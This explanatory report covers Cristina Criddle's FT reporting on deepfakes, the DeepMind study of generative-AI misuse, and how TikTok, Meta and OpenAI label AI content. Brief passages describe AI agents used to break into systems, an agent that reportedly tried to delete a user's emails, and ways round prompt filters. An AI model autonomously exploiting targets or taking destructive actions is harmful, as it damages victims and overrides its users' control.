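# Cristina Criddle's reporting on deepfakes, AI-generated content labelling and elections

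## Who Cristina Criddle is and what she reported on synthetic media

Cristina Criddle is a San Francisco-based journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper. In 2023 and 2024 she wrote a handful of articles about AI-generated images and video, the companies whose tools produce them, and the platforms and regulators that have to deal with the results. Much of this work appeared around the 2024 elections, when officials, researchers and technology companies feared that faked recordings of politicians would mislead voters.

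Before joining the FT, Criddle was a technology reporter at the BBC. She presented on television, radio and podcasts there and produced *The Instagram Effect*, a documentary about the app and its users' wellbeing, according to HubSpot's speaker profile, *Cristina Criddle*. She then spent three years as the FT's technology correspondent in London before moving to California, according to Speakers Corner's agency biography, *Cristina Criddle*. She won gold at the MHP Group's 30 To Watch journalism awards in 2023 and a San Francisco Press Award in 2024. She also reports on TikTok, whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, has admitted that its staff improperly accessed location data through her personal TikTok account in 2022 to try to identify her FT sources, according to Speakers Associates' *Cristina Criddle*.

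### Deepfakes and the election year

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio clip that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Synthetic media is broader and includes any image, video, audio or text produced by generative AI, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Many writers use these terms more loosely. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, described deepfakes as synthetic video or audio, which excludes still images but includes clips of an invented narrator who resembles no real person.

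The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* describes two of the best-known American cases of 2024. In one, a robocall imitated President Joe Biden's voice and asked people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, which is a deepfake by any definition. In the other, Donald Trump shared a post with many AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. If the women were invented, the pictures are synthetic media but not deepfakes in the strict sense, though the institute calls them deepfakes.

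Convincing deepfakes also make it easier for people to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. For example, a minister secretly recorded agreeing to take a bribe may now avoid having to explain the conversation by suggesting that AI generated the recording. This tactic only requires the public to know that such fakes are possible, so even well-meant warnings about deepfakes can make it more effective.

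All of this became news in 2024 because of that year's elections. Bangladesh voted in January, India in the spring, Britain in July and the United States in November, and by then anyone with a browser could generate images or clone a voice. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, linked experts' alarm to this "spate of elections" and to the stark divisions between China, Russia, Iran and the West. In *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, TikTok recalls that it and some of the largest technology companies pledged at that year's Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI in elections. In June, Criddle covered a study of how people misuse generative AI in the Financial Times article *Political deepfakes top list of malicious AI use, DeepMind finds*, and noted that deepfakes of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, were already circulating on TikTok, X and Instagram.

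### Disney posters and a new regulator

Criddle's first article on the subject, from November 2023, was about pet owners on TikTok and Instagram who used Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which turns written prompts into pictures, to make film posters of their dogs in the style of Disney's Pixar studio. Influencers told their followers what to type. The posters had a recognisable Disney logo, and Microsoft then blocked the word "Disney". Anyone who entered it saw a notice that the prompt broke the company's policies. One person familiar with Disney's approach suggested to the Financial Times that Disney had reported concerns about copyright or intellectual property. Disney declined to comment, and Microsoft would not discuss commercial conversations.

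Microsoft soon lifted the block on the word, and the tool kept drawing the logo, but now with misspellings or a blurred font. Andrew White, a partner at the intellectual property firm Mathys & Squire, told the paper that reproducing the logo was clear trademark infringement and suggested this might be why the system was jumbling it. He may be right, but image generators of that period garbled all kinds of lettering, so the misspellings may not have had a legal motive. White considered the posters more fun than fraud, but called it an "unresolved issue" whether the models' makers had trained them on Disney's material.

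404 Media, a technology news site that followed up the FT's report, wrote that people had been using the same tool to make fake Disney and Pixar posters since at least May. In October, images in the style of a Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust went viral after starting on the message board 4chan. A prompt filter was weak protection against either use because it restricts what people type without changing what the model can draw. A determined user can describe a Pixar poster without naming Disney, just as a user could describe a head of state without naming them.

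Microsoft also told the FT, in a line that bears more directly on deepfakes, that artists, celebrities and organisations could ask it to limit the creation of images associated with their names. This opt-out leaves the work to the person whose likeness is at stake. A candidate for a town council, unlike a film star with staff to file such a request, may not know that the option exists.

In January 2024 Criddle reported that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had built a team of nearly 350 people to work on online safety, including recruits from senior jobs at Meta, Microsoft and Google, and planned to hire another 100 that year. Techdirt's *Around 450 People Will Be Working On The Enforcement* quotes the passage and describes the underlying law as badly drafted, but treats the staffing as a glimpse of how it would work in practice. UKTN (2024), a British technology news site, explained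 in its account of the FT's story that the law, the Online Safety Act, passed the previous October, makes technology companies responsible for monitoring, preventing and removing harmful content.

Of the articles on the list, this one has the least to do with synthetic media. Ofcom's headcount is little guide to how it would handle a deepfake of a candidate, and the Act covers such a clip only if it falls under one of the law's categories of harm. The hiring policy is still relevant, because someone who has run content moderation at Meta knows which of Meta's answers to doubt. That is presumably why Ofcom hired such people, though they also bring their old employers' sense of what is feasible.

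### The Sora test

By the spring of 2024, attention had shifted from what the technology could do with pictures to what it could do with video. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was showing its video generator, Sora, to media executives to build enthusiasm and calm fears about jobs, but had not released it to the public. In May, Criddle tested Sora for the Financial Times in *How good is OpenAI’s Sora video model*, with additional reporting by her colleague Madhumita Murgia.

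Professionals in advertising, animation and commercial property each wrote a prompt for a video they might use at work. OpenAI reworded some of the prompts, which it said gave better-quality results, then ran the prompts through Sora and sent back the clips. The FT entered both the original and the reworded prompts into the most advanced models of two competitors, Runway and Pika, and the professionals commented on the resulting videos. Their remarks appear in full in a reprint, the Financial Times' *AI video throwdown*.

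Charlotte Bunyan, co-founder of the brand consultancy Arq, asked for a supermarket campaign set in a fantastical playground. She preferred Sora because its people stayed consistent from frame to frame and it rendered parts of the playground that the others left out. Runway came second. It glitched less than Pika in the version with adults, but its playground was sparse. Pika's adults seemed surreal to her, but she liked its version with children, which she found the most joyful of all. She thought she could use the Sora clip, with some human editing, as a taster for a client.

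Bunyan also noticed that OpenAI had changed "children" in her prompt to "people", a detail more relevant to deepfakes than to supermarkets. She wondered whether this was a safeguarding measure or whether the model's training data included too few children. The FT's account doesn't include an answer from OpenAI. The reworded prompt specified only "people", and Sora produced a white man with brown hair and a beard, which she thought raised a question about bias.

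The animator Alex Williams, whose credits include *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* and *The Lion King*, had hoped for a short film with a beginning, middle and end, but did not get one. Heads changed shape, flamingos merged into other flamingos, and the footage had what he called a "slight morphy quality" that made it unsuitable for clients. He was still impressed. Williams, who has worked in animation since the 1980s, called this the biggest change of his career, bigger than the switch from hand-drawn to computer animation, which he had at first resisted.

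Ashley Shakibai, a production manager at the property agents OBI, wanted a promotional film for a commercial building in Manchester. Sora's video began reasonably well, but the transition between shots was poor and the people meant to be walking through the building were missing. It ended with a photorealistic couple talking in a coffee shop, a shot Shakibai said the firm would use. Pika's video seemed to reflect little of the prompt beyond "sunny day". In Runway's video, people walked forwards and then backwards.

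The test is weak evidence for comparing the three systems. There was only one prompt per industry, and the judges' comments suggest that they knew which company had made each clip. OpenAI also tuned the wording and operated its own model, while its competitors were given prompts that others had written or tuned for Sora. The test is better evidence that the technology had visible faults in May 2024 even under favourable conditions, because OpenAI had every reason to send its best work and the clips still had melting flamingos in them. It is less clear whether those faults would have kept a voter from being fooled. Nobody in the test tried to depict a real person or deceive anyone, and a client paying for an advertisement looks harder at a clip than someone scrolling past it on a phone.

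Williams expected the morphing to be smoothed out, while Shakibai doubted that AI would ever quite reach the perfection the property business wants. So far, Williams's prediction has held up better. OpenAI released Sora widely at the end of 2024, competing with Google and Runway in a race that could bring a flood of deepfakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025). CODE Magazine judged its successor, Sora 2, a notable leap in physical realism, although Notebookcheck reported that fights, hugs and people playing instruments still broke down quickly.

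### WhatsApp, and the rest of the FT's coverage

Criddle's last relevant article of 2024 was an October interview with Alice Newton-Rex, director of product at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Deepfakes are hard to detect or label on WhatsApp because it encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them. WhatsApp has no readable copy of a private video, so it can't scan one for signs of AI as TikTok can scan a public post.

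Stephen Arnold's blog post *META and Another PR Content Marketing Play* (ArnoldIT, 2024) reproduces Newton-Rex's answer on abuse, which was mostly about spread and behaviour. Newton-Rex said WhatsApp limits how easily people can discover strangers and how far a message can go viral, and uses the signals it has to find and ban scammers, spammers and fake accounts. On misinformation, it works with outside parties such as law enforcement and fact-checkers, who can assess only the messages that somebody shows them.

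Arnold thought the interview far too gentle and wanted to know what data supported these statements. WhatsApp gave some in the Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*. It said that a limit it set in 2019, which let users forward a message to only five chats at once, had cut forwarding by more than 25 per cent, and that it added tighter limits in 2020 for messages that had already spread widely. The 25 per cent figure includes recipes and family photographs as well as rumours, so nobody outside the company can use it to work out how much false material the limit stopped.

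Newton-Rex also repeated that WhatsApp would not break its encryption even if the Online Safety Act required it to, which could bring the company into conflict with the Ofcom team that Criddle had described in January. Arnold doubted that WhatsApp could maintain this position, given France's action against Pavel Durov, the founder of the rival service Telegram.

Other FT journalists have covered deepfakes more directly than Criddle has, and their work is easily mistaken for hers. Hannah Murphy hosted the FT podcast series *The trouble with deepfakes*, in which a woman named Anita discovers that someone has made deepfake pornography of her and that having it removed is slow and expensive. The series also has an episode on the liar's dividend. Tim Harford, an FT columnist, wrote the January 2024 magazine feature. The March 2026 video about how people make and use deepfakes is by Melissa Heikkilä.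 AIDIRECTORY's *Financial Times video shows how deepfakes are made and used* is about that video. It is safest to credit two FT news reports from May 2024, one about TikTok's labels and the other about disinformation made with OpenAI's tools, to the paper alone.

Criddle has since made her own podcast series, *Artificial Intimacy*, about people's attachments to AI. Its final episode, which appears in the same Financial Times podcast feed as Murphy's series, includes Michael Bommer, who created an AI version of himself to live on after his death when he learned he was dying. Like a deepfake, a recording of this AI version would make a real person appear to say things he never said, but with his consent and without deceiving anyone.

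## The DeepMind study of how generative AI is misused

Criddle reported figures on the misuse of generative AI in *Political deepfakes top list of malicious AI use, DeepMind finds*, which the Financial Times published in June 2024, the week before Britain's general election. The figures came from a study by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that researches online threats.

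Criddle's article opens with the study's finding that deepfakes of politicians and celebrities were "far more prevalent" than efforts to use AI in cyber attacks. Making realistic fakes of people was almost twice as common as the next misuse, which she described as using text tools such as chatbots to produce false information for posting online. The most common goal was to shape public opinion, at 27 per cent of uses. The second most common was to make money, for example by selling fake nude images of real people or mass-producing fake news articles. Most incidents involved easily accessible tools that need little technical skill.

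Nahema Marchal, the study's lead author, told the Financial Times that people had understandably worried about sophisticated cyber attacks, but her team mostly saw "fairly common misuses" that might attract less notice. Criddle also quoted Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute on the long-term risk to democracy, and mentioned a report OpenAI had published the month before on influence operations that used its tools. She gave the sample's size, dates and sources, but not the researchers' warnings about what such a sample leaves out.

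### How the researchers collected and sorted the cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, drew a first list of tactics from earlier research on malicious uses of AI, then collected real cases to test and extend it. They defined misuse as deliberate use of generative AI that may cause harm, and attacks on the AI systems themselves. This definition excludes cases where a chatbot invents facts when nobody has prompted it to deceive.

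The researchers identified possible abuses with a proprietary "social listening" tool, which gathers material from millions of sources including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They also searched by hand for articles published between 1 January 2023 and 5 March 2024, pairing terms for AI tools with words such as "harm", "fake" and "victim". The search terms included "deepfake" but not "malware", "phishing" or "hacking", although "attack" and "malicious" would have caught many stories about these. After removing duplicates and irrelevant material, they had 191 cases.

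Two authors read each report independently and noted the tactics in it. They added categories as they found new patterns and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They do not say how often they disagreed at first, so it is hard to judge how reliable the categories are.

A tactic is what somebody did with the AI, and a goal is why they did it. The main tactics were:

- **Impersonation:** acting as a real person, as in the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice.
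- **Appropriated likeness:** using or altering a real person's appearance, usually in a still picture. Someone changed photographs of detained Indian wrestlers to make them smile.
- **Sockpuppeting:** creating people who do not exist, such as the fake accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit.
- **Falsification:** fabricating events, objects or documents, such as an explosion at the Pentagon.
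- **Scaling and amplification:** using AI to produce or spread material in bulk.

The researchers put sexual images made without consent in a separate category, whichever technique produced them. A case could involve several tactics, but they assigned it only one goal, the one they thought was primary. They inferred this goal from press accounts and call the result an "educated guess".

### Were political deepfakes the largest group?

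The table condenses the counts that Marchal and colleagues give for each combination of tactic and goal.

| Tactic | Shaping opinion | Scams and fraud | Profit | Harassment | Other goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 20 | 22 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 55 |
| Scaling and amplification | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 8 | 34 |
| Sockpuppeting | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Falsification | 14 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 29 |
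| Sexual images without consent | 1 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| Appropriated likeness | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| All other tactics | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 40 | 58 |
| **Total** | **66** | **45** | **51** | **16** | **71** | **249** |

The entries add up to 249 rather than 191 because a case appears once for each tactic it involves. The 27 per cent in Criddle's article is 66 out of 249, so it is a share of entries, although the researchers call it a share of cases. Shaping opinion has the most entries of any goal, but its lead in cases would be smaller if people trying to sway opinion tended to combine more tactics than people trying to make money.

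"Almost twice as common" is harder to match to the data. Impersonation has 55 entries, about 1.6 times as many as the next tactic, scaling and amplification, which has 34. The ratio is close to two only when impersonation is compared with falsification, which came fourth. The researchers also linked falsification to images more often than to text, 16 times compared with 12. The FT ran its own chart with the article and may have grouped the tactics differently.

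Impersonation was the most common tactic and shaping opinion was the most common goal, but only 20 of the 191 cases, about a tenth, combined the two. Impersonation for fraud was slightly more common, with 22 cases. Some of these frauds used public figures to advertise fake investments, so someone who impersonated a prime minister could have been trying to take people's savings rather than influence their votes.

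The headline is better supported if deepfakes also include still pictures of real people and sexual images made without consent. By this definition, 33 entries are deepfakes meant to shape opinion, compared with 27 for fraud, 14 for profit and 12 for harassment. That lead is only six entries, and the researchers had to guess people's motives. The 33 entries may also cover fewer than 33 cases, because a case with two of these tactics appears twice.

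The other half of the 66 opinion entries were for tactics that don't involve a real person's likeness. For example, party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand shared synthetic pictures of urban decay and homelessness, and consultants working for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent flattering news stories for her campaign website. Political deepfakes made up at most 13 per cent of all entries, so anyone who took the 27 per cent as their share would have roughly doubled the real figure.

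Editors usually write headlines, so Criddle may not have chosen hers. Her opening sentence, about "politicians and celebrities", is closer to the data than the headline is. Ars Technica reprinted the article under a headline that was even further from the data, *Political deepfakes are the most popular way to misuse AI* (2024).

Her point about technical skill is better supported. In nearly nine out of ten entries, people exploited the tools' ordinary capabilities rather than attacking the AI systems. Most of the attacks were researchers' demonstrations, and Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world examples, one to stop AI companies from scraping copyrighted art and another to offer an uncensored chatbot. They did not grade each case by difficulty, so "minimal technical expertise" is their overall judgement. It is plausible because the most common tactic mostly involved cloned voices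 and fake video, which consumer tools can produce.

### What press reports leave out

The study counts each case once, however much damage it did. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024), a summary for a general audience, describes an employee who reportedly transferred HK$200 million, about US$26 million, after an online meeting in which every other participant was a computer-generated imposter. That case counts the same as a single doctored photograph. The counts also don't measure audience size, so they can't show whether the deepfakes aimed at voters reached many of them or changed their minds.

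The study also covered only cases that had become public. The researchers acknowledge that journalists favour sensational incidents and that companies may keep attacks on themselves private. They would like a system similar to the aviation industry's for pooling anonymised safety data. They also describe their results as a snapshot of an early period, when most of the misused models took only text prompts. Marchal and Xu add that the study did not compare generative AI with older methods such as ordinary image editing, which anecdotal evidence suggested remained more common.

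404 Media, some of whose articles were in the sample, thought the method undercounted the harm, above all from sexual images made without consent. Many publications avoid the subject, and one article may cover more abuse than a reporter can count. A man who sold such images through Patreon, a subscription site, had made 53,190 of them before Patreon closed his account following 404 Media's inquiries. Under the study's rules, he would count as one case. 404 Media still judged a paper of this kind "directionally likely to be accurate", which may be too generous. If the press underreports sexual images far more than fake politicians, the study's ranking could be wrong as well as its totals.

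404 Media focused more on another of the paper's findings, that many harmful uses don't break the tools' rules. People who flood Facebook with AI-generated pictures may violate Facebook's policies, but they are using the image generators as intended. The site also found it curious that a paper by Google researchers left out Google's own part in building such tools, and cited Google's search summaries that told people to eat glue. That example falls outside the study because nobody was misusing the summaries, though a definition of misuse that excludes a product's own failures is convenient for the company that makes it.

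### The comparison with cyber attacks

The claim that deepfakes were far more prevalent than AI-assisted cyber attacks had the weakest support of any in Criddle's article. Only three of the 249 entries had a cyber attack as their goal, and they may represent just two cases. The researchers classified fake websites and tutorial videos that spread malware as fraud, and counting these as cyber attacks would have raised the number. An even bigger problem is that deepfakes are easier to detect. A deepfake of a politician is of little use unless people see it, and some of those people will be journalists. A hacker who uses AI to write or disguise malicious code has good reason to hide it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

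By late 2026, AI-assisted attacks had become much easier to see. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

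The attackers use what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. An AI model uses the framework to search the target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tries to exploit them in quick succession. Attackers pair the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that gave it a route into a database.

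The NCSC's account fits one of the DeepMind study's findings rather well. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the frameworks make a typical attacker's work faster, cheaper and more thorough but provide no new capability. As with cloned voices in 2023, AI has made an old kind of wrongdoing easier for people with modest skills.

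The agency did not publish a total that could be compared with the number of deepfakes. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that 16 security companies surveyed by Reuters blamed AI for increases in breaches of between 30 and 100 per cent. The sample is small, the firms were describing their own workload, and the increase does not show how many breaches involved AI.

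Newer incident counts still include far more deepfakes than cyber attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put 27 of them under scams and impersonation, 25 under political and civic influence, 12 under sexual imagery and 11 under AI agents and cyber security. Fewer than 11 were deliberate cyber attacks, because the last group includes mishaps, such as an agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the same database. In its count, which runs into 2025, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

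These figures can't settle the comparison either. Atherton's batch ends before the rise that the NCSC describes, and the database depends on public reports, as the DeepMind study did. Atherton also warns against treating the groups as measures of how often each harm occurs. More than half of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and searched back through the local news for more.

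## How TikTok, Meta and OpenAI label AI-generated content

Before a platform can put an AI label on a post, it has to find out whether AI made or altered the content. The platform can ask the person posting, read information attached to the file, look for a signal hidden in the picture or sound, or run software that guesses from the content whether AI was used. TikTok and Meta combine several of these methods. OpenAI, whose tools make images and videos, supplies some of the information the platforms read.

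### How a platform learns that AI made a post

Creator disclosure requires the person who posts AI-generated content to declare it, usually by switching on a setting before publishing. The platform then labels the post. The method works for any file from any tool and costs almost nothing, but it depends on honesty. Someone passing off a fake as news has much more reason to hide its origin than someone posting AI art for fun.

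Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the main standard, Content Credentials. A generator that supports the standard writes a record stating that AI made the image, adds a short code computed from the image's contents, and signs both with a cryptographic key. A platform can then check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. This is strong evidence of origin as long as the record stays attached to the file. But some generators attach no metadata, and users can easily strip it before sharing, as the Oversight Board pointed out in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

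A watermark is a visible or invisible signal in the pixels or sound of a file that marks it as AI-generated. Anyone can see a visible watermark without special software, but it's also easy to crop out. Only people with software that detects its pattern can check a file for an invisible watermark. An invisible watermark can survive a screenshot because the signal is part of the picture, though heavy editing may destroy it.

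A detection model estimates from the content itself whether AI generated it, giving a probability or score. It is the only one of the four methods that needs no cooperation from the person posting or from the company whose tool they used, but it makes mistakes. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that its detector recognised about 98 per cent of images from its generator DALL-E 3, but flagged only 5 to 10 per cent of images from other companies' generators. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of images that AI had not made. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, a platform checking 100 million genuine photographs would mislabel 500,000.

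### A DALL-E 3 image and its screenshot

Suppose someone asks DALL-E 3, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, for a realistic photograph of a flooded polling station. OpenAI attaches signed Content Credentials to the image. When the person posts it on TikTok, the platform reads the credentials and adds an AI label, even if the person didn't disclose that the image was AI-generated.

If the person posts a screenshot of the image instead, the phone has created a new file with no credentials, so a label depends on the other three methods. TikTok's rules require the person to declare the image, but they may not do so. A watermark would help only if the picture contained one that TikTok could read. TikTok adds its own watermark to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials, so it might recognise a copy saved from the first post. It could not recognise a screenshot of the original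 download this way, because that picture had never passed through TikTok.

That leaves the detection model, but detection tools can also be less effective on images that someone has blurred, screenshotted or compressed, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation.

### TikTok

TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-generated video, images and audio but not on basic edits, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026). TikTok adopted Content Credentials in May 2024, which let it label content made with other companies' tools without relying on the person who posted it.

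TikTok announced invisible watermarks in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (November 2025). It said other labels may disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. TikTok adds the watermarks to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. Only TikTok can read them, which makes them harder for others to remove but also means Facebook and X can't use them to identify AI-generated videos reposted from TikTok.

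In the same announcement, TikTok reported that its methods together had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos. This total doesn't show how often TikTok fails to label AI-generated videos, because the number that went unlabelled is unknown. It also doesn't separate videos that creators declared as AI-generated from those TikTok detected itself, although the labels now give users that information.

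TikTok joined the C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). That month it said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine, as Southern (2026) reported in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*. Looking at whole accounts is sensible because a pattern across hundreds of posts is harder to disguise than a single picture.

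The latest changes came in November 2026. *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026) describes a likeness tool that lets public figures report unauthorised AI content directly to TikTok's safety teams. Another tool, open to all users, provides information about AI content but covers only material made in TikTok's and ByteDance's own apps, so it would not help with the polling station screenshot.

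### Meta and the "Made with AI" label

Meta has required advertisers to disclose AI use in political adverts since January 2024. The rule covers images, video and audio about elections, politics or social issues, including material made with other companies' tools. For other adverts, according to its help page, Meta labels images that advertisers create or substantially edit with its own generative tools, but not those made with other companies' tools.

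Meta's labels for ordinary posts grew out of a case that didn't involve AI. In 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment so that it looked like inappropriate touching. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed with Meta that the clip broke no rule, but recommended labelling misleading altered media rather than removing it. Meta announced a "Made with AI" label in April 2024 and began applying it in May. In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková (2026) sees a broader move from removing content to labelling it and leaving users to judge.

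Photographers objected almost at once to Meta's "Made with AI" label. Meta relied on the metadata that editing software writes into files, and several Adobe Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had barely changed the picture. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), the final image might be at least 99 per cent free of AI. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which no longer implied that AI had made the whole picture.

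The new wording did not change which pictures received a label. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) complained that Meta still treated someone who used Photoshop like someone who generated an entire image. The metadata had been accurate, but Meta had mistakenly used the same label for both. In September Meta moved the label into a post's menu if AI had only edited the content, and kept it on display if AI had generated the content.

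### What Meta's labels missed

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. The labels appeared more than 380 billion times on Facebook, but people tapped them or took some other action only about 26 million times, or roughly once in 15,000 appearances. Meta counts a view whenever a label loads, so the view count doesn't show how many people noticed the labels.

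That month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported finding 169 Facebook posts with images of invented Americans, many of them military veterans, endorsing candidates or policies in the US election. These images are synthetic media rather than deepfakes. The posts had 2.4 million likes, comments and shares, and none had an AI label. Some commenters thanked the invented veterans for their service. Six of the ten pages responsible had at least one administrator outside the United States, most often in Morocco.

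The researchers found the pages by scrolling Facebook with an account under a false name, then collected posts from 1 July to 22 October that had more than 100 likes. A commercial detection model classified 64 per cent of the images as probably made by AI. For the other 36 per cent, the researchers relied on signs such as distorted hands and on the page's record of posting AI images, so some of those may be genuine. Even excluding that 36 per cent, more than 100 likely AI images had no label. Ten pages are too few to estimate how often Facebook's labels fail overall.

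Meta's rules at the time help to explain the result. The company required users to declare realistic video and audio but, according to its help page, did "not require a label for images". It looked for AI images by reading their metadata. If a picture of a fake veteran had no metadata, Meta could not label it automatically, and the person who posted it did not have to declare it.

The Oversight Board found that Meta could automatically label only still images, while labels on video and audio depended on users' declarations or a decision by Meta's policy staff. The Board's March 2026 decision concerned a video posted on 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, that claimed to show destruction in Haifa, Israel. The Facebook page that posted it posed as a news source and had 161,000 followers. The video had more than 700,000 views.

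Several things should have alerted Meta. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, some commenters said AI had made it, and it showed unrealistic white birds. The news agency AFP had debunked a nearly identical video from TikTok. One of Meta's systems sent the post to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because they had too much other material. When the Board took up the case, Meta said too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

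The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which is for AI content particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply this label, and they rarely review such posts. The Board told Meta to use the label far more often and to invest in better detection. It also asked Meta to attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools produce, after a study found credentials on only some of their output, even though Meta sits on the steering committee of the C2PA, which develops the Content Credentials standard.

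In May 2026 the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN (2026) argued that the standard for this label is too high. In a comment to the Board about an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, it said a label should appear whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

### Meta's new rule

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its disclosure rule to realistic still images, closing the gap the fake veterans had exposed, and set a clearer penalty. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), if Meta detects realistic AI content without a label, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account, and accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. Users can add the label or ask for a review. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt, and a label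 does not reduce a post's reach.

This gives honest but careless users a good reason to comply. It does less to deter people determined to deceive, because Meta can penalise only what it detects. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) explains that, according to Meta's policy page, detection depends on metadata and Meta cannot label every AI-generated item. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) questions whether Meta will enforce the rule, given how much deceptive AI material it already leaves up.

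### OpenAI and people's likenesses

OpenAI joined the C2PA's steering committee in May 2024. It had started adding Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images earlier that year. OpenAI can mark a file when it creates it, but can't control what happens to the file afterwards. Its video generator Sora 2, launched in September 2025, added a visible moving watermark and embedded metadata to videos. Within days, 404 Media reported that websites were offering to remove the watermark.

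Labels also could not resolve many of the complaints about Sora 2, because people may object to appearing in a video without their consent even if every viewer knows that AI made it. The Sora app let users upload their own face and decide who could use it, and OpenAI said it blocked depictions of living public figures who had not agreed to them. It was more permissive about depicting people who had died, but in October 2025, after users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It said representatives of recently deceased public figures could also request a pause.

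The protection for living people also failed at times. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora 2 had reproduced his voice and likeness without his consent. In a joint statement that month with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its restrictions. Requiring permission first protects people better than the opt-out that Microsoft described to the FT in 2023, but only if the software reliably identifies the person requested in a prompt.

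### Do labels change what people believe?

A deepfake may still influence people who notice its label. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants were first warned that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

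Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested written policy arguments on about 1,600 Americans. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. This finding is less troubling than the deepfake result, and matters less for elections, because an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it, whereas a fake confession has no value as evidence once people know it is fake. The platforms' labels may well have less effect than warnings in an experiment, because a small "AI info" tag is easier to miss in a busy feed.

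### The legal duties

The European Union's main rule on marking AI content is Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT explains that a July amendment postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk AI systems but left this date in place. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

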